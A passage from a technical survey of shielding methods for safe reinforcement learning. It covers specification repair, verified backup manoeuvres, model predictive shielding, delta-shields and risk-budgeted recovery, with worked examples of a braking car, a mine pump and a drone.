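The specification is written in GR(1), a fragment of temporal logic that states what the system guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. GR(1) can express safety properties and goals that the system must reach repeatedly, and tools can solve the resulting games in polynomial time. When a monitor detects that the environment has broken an assumption, the software pauses the agent and repairs the specification in two steps. It first weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. If a shield for the original guarantees still exists, the software computes it and stops. Otherwise, it computes a strategy that the environment could use to force a violation, and uses this counterexample to find weaker guarantees that the system can keep.

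For the mine, the software removes the assumption about methane and high water. It then weakens the first guarantee, so that the pump has to run after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired guarantees are enforceable and that the current state lies in the new winning region, so the agent can continue without a deadlock. They note that the software could have weakened the methane rule instead. The pumping rule was weakened because running the pump in methane is so dangerous, so the repair still depends on a judgement about priorities.

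They trained agents while the assumption held and then tested them in a mine where it could fail.

| Controller | Average reward in the test | Episodes that met the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with original shield, which lets any action through in a conflict | $-747$ | 0% |
| Fixed controller for the repaired specification | $-1{,}018$ | 100% |
| Agent with adaptive shield | $-765$ | 100% |

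The adaptive shield earned only slightly less reward than the original, and the learning agent did much better than the fixed controller. But "100%" refers to the repaired guarantees, so a mine that floods while methane is present counts as a success because the new rule no longer requires the pump to run.

In a second test, based on the Atari game Seaquest, a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The researchers made the oxygen run down twice as fast below a certain level. The original shield failed in every test episode because its winning region was based on the wrong rate. The adaptive shield kept the oxygen rule and dropped two of the rescue goals, and the submarine never ran out of oxygen.

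The pause during a repair is acceptable for a pump but not for a fast-moving car. The paper adds that repeated rounds of learning and checking can become slow for large specifications.

### Setting the limits beforehand

After weakening, the proof covers only the weaker requirement. If the comfort limit of the braking car rises from 2 to 3, passengers can no longer be promised a limit of 2, and a supplier's certification of the stricter shield no longer matches what the car does. Someone therefore has to decide in advance how far each requirement may be weakened. Chu and colleagues build such a limit into their method, so it can fail to find a solution. The repair method of Georgescu and colleagues looks for the mildest change that works, but it sets no limit on weakening, and in the worst case it could end with a guarantee that requires nothing.

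The limit also determines how late a concession can still help. When the car is 20 metres from the wall at speed 10, it is in a trap, but raising the comfort limit to 3 is enough to save it. If it instead accelerates to 12, as the distance-seeking agent does, it is 8 metres from the wall one step later and needs a limit of 6. If the comfort limit can be raised to at most 4, weakening it in the trap would therefore save the car, but weakening it one step later, at the conflict, would not. Software that loosens requirements only when no allowed action remains will need larger concessions, and sometimes no permitted concession will be enough.

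Designers can avoid this by combining weakening with a lexicographic preference. They rank the weakest acceptable version of every requirement first and the full versions below. For the car, the wall requirement and a braking limit of 4 would come first, followed by the usual limit of 2. From any state in which the car can keep the weak versions together, the shield guarantees them forever, and it also guarantees the limit of 2 wherever possible. The designers have to solve the joint game before the car drives, so they learn in advance if their minimums are too strict for the car to keep together from its starting state.

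## Fallback actions

When the joint game is too large to solve, designers often give the machine a simple fallback, such as braking or landing, for when its normal choice is unavailable. The term can mean either a default action or a verified backup. A default action is what the software does when the shields have no allowed action in common. A verified backup is a manoeuvre combined with a filter that keeps the machine in states from which the manoeuvre preserves every property.

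According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designers need a default action for any state outside the winning region. This can be a predefined action or the safest one available. A default is easy to add and keeps invalid commands from reaching the motors. However, if the shields are maximally permissive, no action in a conflict state can guarantee every property, so the default only determines which property the machine puts at risk. In the squeeze, a default climb has the same effect as ranking terrain first. When the braking car is 2 metres from the wall at speed 4, a full stop breaks the comfort limit and braking by 2 hits the wall.

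### The condition for a verified backup

Let $b$ be a rule that fixes one action $b(s)$ for each state, and let $R$ be the set of states from which following $b$ keeps all the properties forever, whatever the environment does. The filter allows an action only if every outcome lies in $R$:

$$\sigma_R(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq R \,\}$$

(To cover limits on the actions themselves, such as the comfort limit, the model can send every forbidden action to a bad state.)

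A machine that starts in $R$ never runs out of actions. If following $b$ from $s$ satisfies all the properties, so does following it from any state that the first step can lead to. Every outcome of $b(s)$ therefore lies in $R$, and the filter always allows at least $b(s)$. $R$ also lies inside the joint winning region, because $b$ is a strategy that satisfies all the properties from every state in $R$.

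Finding $R$ is easier than solving a game because the backward computation only checks $b(s)$ in each state instead of searching for a good action. The software can also skip this computation and check states as they come up. Before executing an action, it simulates the backup from each possible outcome and checks for safety violations. If the environment is deterministic, this takes a single simulated run.

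A shared backup also makes it possible to build the shields separately again. Let $R_i$ be the set of states from which $b$ keeps property $i$. Then

$$R = R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

Every team here assumes the same strategy. The corresponding equation fails for winning regions because each region may rely on a different one. Each team can compute its own $R_i$ and build a shield that allows the actions that keep the system inside it. In $R$, all these shields allow $b(s)$, so they cannot conflict there. The teams have to agree on the manoeuvre, and each team's model has to include whatever the manoeuvre depends on.

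Suppose the drone's two teams agree on a backup that takes the detour at the start, continues in the valley and climbs in the squeeze. The traffic team can then no longer count on a descent. Its check removes the squeeze, where climbing would hit the other aircraft, and then the valley. Its shield therefore forbids entering the valley, even though neither team has looked at the other's property.

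### The choice of manoeuvre

For the braking car, an obvious backup is to brake by 2 in each step until the car stops (or by 1 from speed 1). This is the hardest braking that the comfort limit permits, so $R$ equals the joint winning region and the filter is the joint shield. The software only has to simulate one braking run to reject accelerating from speed 8 to 10 at 30 metres.

With a gentler backup, $R$ is smaller. A car that brakes by 1 in each step travels $v(v-1)/2$ metres from speed $v$ before it stops. At speed 10 it needs more than 45 metres, whereas with the harder backup it needs more than 20. At speed 8 with 30 metres left, the filter would allow only 6 or 7 as the next speed, although 8 and 9 are also safe.

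In the drone's model, no backup can save the drone once it is in the valley, because it can only continue. If the engineers add an action, "turn back", that returns the drone to the start, a backup can turn back in the valley and take the detour at the start. This backup keeps both properties, so the filter now lets the drone enter the valley. The filter still forbids the drone to continue, because it might end up in the squeeze. The new action is useful only if the drone can see whether the way is clear while it can still turn around, and no aircraft arrives after it has looked. The drone can then fly through the valley when the way is clear and turn back when it is not. The teams also have to recompute their shields, which don't yet list the new action.

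### Model predictive shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turned this kind of check into a method for robots with continuous states. Its backup uses a recovery policy to try to bring the robot to a safe resting point and an equilibrium policy to keep it there. For a walking robot, the resting point is standing upright.

At each step, the software simulates the learned policy's proposed action and then up to $N$ steps of the backup. If the simulated robot reaches a safe resting point without entering an unsafe state, the real robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it takes one step of the backup. Because the software repeats this check at every step, a running robot that has to slow down can speed up again as soon as it is safe to do so.

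The recovery policy can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it always works. The software lets the robot move to a new state only after the simulation shows that the policy works from there, so a poor recovery policy makes the robot overcautious but not unsafe. If the check runs out of time, the software can treat the state as unrecoverable. The bounded simulation also avoids the weakness of plain lookahead, because the simulated robot must end at a point where it can stay safe forever.

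The check takes time proportional to $N$, while computing a shield in advance can take time exponential in the number of state variables. But Bastani assumes that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the robot perceives obstacles accurately. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances.

With several robots, the simplest version treats the team as one large robot. If one robot needs its backup, they all brake. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) switches robots to the backup one group at a time. The software simulates one step in which every robot uses its learned policy, followed by the joint backup, and then switches the robots that would become unsafe. It has to repeat the check because a robot that brakes can endanger another. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots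 brakes for an obstacle, and the robot on the right has to brake to avoid hitting it, while the robot on the left continues. If the search gets stuck, all the robots switch, which is safe from any recoverable state.

Zhang and colleagues tested this over 500 episodes with three or four robots and as many obstacles. With four of each, the learned policies alone kept a robot safe in less than half the cases, even though their training had penalized collisions. Both kinds of shield kept every robot safe in every episode. Switching robots selectively let them reach their goals far more often than braking the whole team, in many cases about ten times as often. With three robots, the success rate was close to that of the unshielded policies, but with four it was well below, probably because the robots got in each other's way and had to brake more. The method needs a central program that knows every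 robot's state and policy, so Brorholt and colleagues argue that it does not scale.

### What a cautious backup costs

A backup can reduce performance in two ways. It may make $R$ smaller than the joint winning region, as with the gentler braking, so the filter forbids some safe actions. The machine may also carry out the backup when the filter rejects an action, even though a better allowed action exists.

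Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the second cost, which they call recovery regret:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\, I(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, b(s))\big) \Big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 in states where the backup takes over and 0 elsewhere, $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected reward from $s$, and $Q^*(s,b(s))$ is the highest expected reward from $s$ when the first action is the backup's. The average is over the states the agent visits. A robot that stops in front of an obstacle it could have driven around has high regret.

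Their method still uses the backup to test which states are recoverable. When the shield rejects an action, a planner searches five steps ahead for the most rewarding sequence of actions that visits only recoverable states, using the learned policy's estimates for the rewards after that. The robot runs the original backup only if the planner finds no such sequence. The learned policy also trains on the planner's choices.

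The hardest of their 13 benchmarks puts the goal behind two rotating circular walls with small openings. In one version, the ordinary method intervened about 240 times per episode and had an average return of $-0.9$, because the backup kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening. The planning method intervened 24 times and had an average return of 13.0. With a single wall, the two methods had the same or nearly the same return. A cautious backup evidently has little effect on returns if the robot rarely needs it, but it can prevent the robot from finishing a task that takes it close to danger.

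Training did not fix this for the ordinary method. In many runs, its shield stepped in more often as training went on, because the policy learned to head straight for the goal and kept encountering the same obstacle. Planning, however, took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimized code and requires a perfect deterministic model. It also leaves $R$ unchanged, so it does not help with safe actions that the backup cannot certify.

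### When stopping is not safe

Most of these backups end with the machine at rest, which for Bastani includes a quadcopter hovering and a swimming robot treading water. Rest is convenient because a machine that is safe and motionless usually stays safe. But the condition on $R$ only requires the backup to keep all the properties satisfied forever, whether or not the machine comes to rest.

On a motorway, a car that stops in its lane avoids the car ahead but may be hit from behind. If the properties include the gap behind, a hard stop is not a verified backup unless the model guarantees that the following driver will brake in time. Pulling over onto the hard shoulder may qualify, but then $R$ excludes every state in which a lorry blocks the way to the shoulder, so the filter would have to keep the car from driving alongside lorries for long.

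An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle at a safe height, which is a valid backup if the model ignores fuel. If the model includes fuel, the aeroplane cannot circle indefinitely, so the backup has to end with a landing and $R$ contains only states from which the aeroplane can reach a runway. Similarly, a drone's backup cannot be to hover indefinitely if the model includes its battery.

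A backup that is safe for one property can violate another. For example, Auto GCAS's pull-up can keep a fighter jet from hitting the ground but steer it into other traffic. To serve as a backup for both properties, the pull-up would have to pass checks for both ground and midair collisions before the jet entered any state that relied on it.

### Shields that always permit their least risky action

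Some probabilistic shields have a fallback built in. For each state, let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state, and let $Q_{\min}(s,a)$ be the lowest achievable probability once the agent has taken action $a$. Heck and colleagues define a $\delta$-shield, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which leaves an action unchanged if

$$\delta \cdot Q_{\min}(s,a) \le V_{\min}(s)$$

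and otherwise replaces it with one of the least risky actions. With $\delta = 0.5$, the agent may take up to twice the unavoidable risk. The least risky action always satisfies the inequality, so one such shield never blocks everything, even in a state where every action is dangerous.

Two shields can still conflict because their least risky actions may differ. Suppose that in a milder version of the squeeze the drone can also hover, and that its choice of action determines the following risks.

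| Action | Risk of hitting terrain | Risk of hitting traffic |
|---|---|---|
| climb | 1% | 20% |
| descend | 20% | 1% |
| hover | 3% | 3% |

With $\delta = 0.5$, each shield accepts a risk of up to 2%. The terrain shield allows only the climb, and the traffic shield allows only the descent. Both reject hovering, although its total risk is at most 6% and either alternative has a risk of at least 20%. Lowering $\delta$ to 0.25 raises the accepted risk to 4%, so both shields allow the drone to hover. Lowering $\delta$ doesn't help if the lowest risk is zero, because then no positive $\delta$ permits any risk. In the original squeeze, climbing has no terrain risk, so the terrain shield forbids the descent for every positive $\delta$.

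Shields for the same property do not have this problem. In the framework of Heck and colleagues, a standard form of shield always accepts the safest actions for its property, so any two such shields built for the same property from the same model both accept those actions.

A $\delta$-shield also does not keep the total risk below a chosen limit. It compares each action with the best the agent could do from that point on, and does not count the risks the agent has already taken. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar failure with a limit of 10% over four steps. An agent can take a certain risky action once and stay within the limit, but a shield that evaluates each step separately allows that action every time. Heck and colleagues prove that for every $\delta$ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which the shield lets the agent make choices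 that no policy within the limit would make.

In the experiments, the lowest achievable risk at the start was always zero, so the $\delta$-shield permitted no risky choices. The experiments also included a variant that limits the added risk instead of the ratio. In a power-management task, a reward-seeking agent reached a bad state with probability 0.479 with or without this variant, although its limits were 1%, 5% and 20%.

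### Recovery with a risk budget

To enforce a limit on total risk, the shield has to track how much risk the agent may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this risk allowance to the state. With each action, the agent also chooses an allowance for each possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these allowances must not exceed the current allowance, and none may be less than the unavoidable risk in its state. If the transition probabilities are known, this method, called ProbShield, keeps the total risk within the limit both during and after training.

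In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), the agent learns two policies: a task policy trained to earn reward and a backup policy trained to minimize the probability of ever violating the safety property. At step $t$, the agent may take the task policy's action if the risk of a violation from taking it and then following the backup policy is below $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise, it takes the backup policy's action. The step budgets $\epsilon_t$ add up to at most $\epsilon$, the accepted total risk, so each could be $\epsilon/T$ in an episode of $T$ steps.

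Their theorem states that the total risk stays within $\epsilon$ if the backup's own risk at the start is below $\epsilon$. The proof seems to miss the case where the backup acts first. The backup can then use up nearly all of $\epsilon$ before the task policy starts to use its step budgets, so the total can exceed $\epsilon$, though not $2\epsilon$. The limit of $\epsilon$ does hold if the backup has no risk at the start.

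RECREG can run with known transition probabilities, with probabilities estimated from data, or with risks learned directly from experience. Only the version with known probabilities has its guarantee from the start of training. The other two need enough data first, and their shields may let unsafe actions through early on. The table compares the known-probability version with ProbShield. "Safety" is the measured share of episodes without a violation.

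| Task | Required safety | RECREG: return | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: return | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | $-21.4$ | 0.951 | $-26.0$ | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Mini Pacman | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

RECREG earned more reward than ProbShield in every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to its simpler choice of actions, since a ProbShield agent must also divide up its risk. Each method fell slightly short of the required safety in one task, by no more than the reported margin of error.

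*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes an earlier version of the idea. The method learns a statistical model of the dynamics and counts a state as recoverable if the backup succeeds from it with high probability. If the shield runs this check at every step, the checks take up most of the training time.

To protect several properties with RECREG, designers can count a violation of any of them as unsafe and train one backup to avoid all violations. If they instead train a separate backup for each property, the terrain backup may learn to climb in the squeeze while the traffic backup learns to descend. The valley would then count as safe under each backup, and the drone could fly into the same conflict as before.
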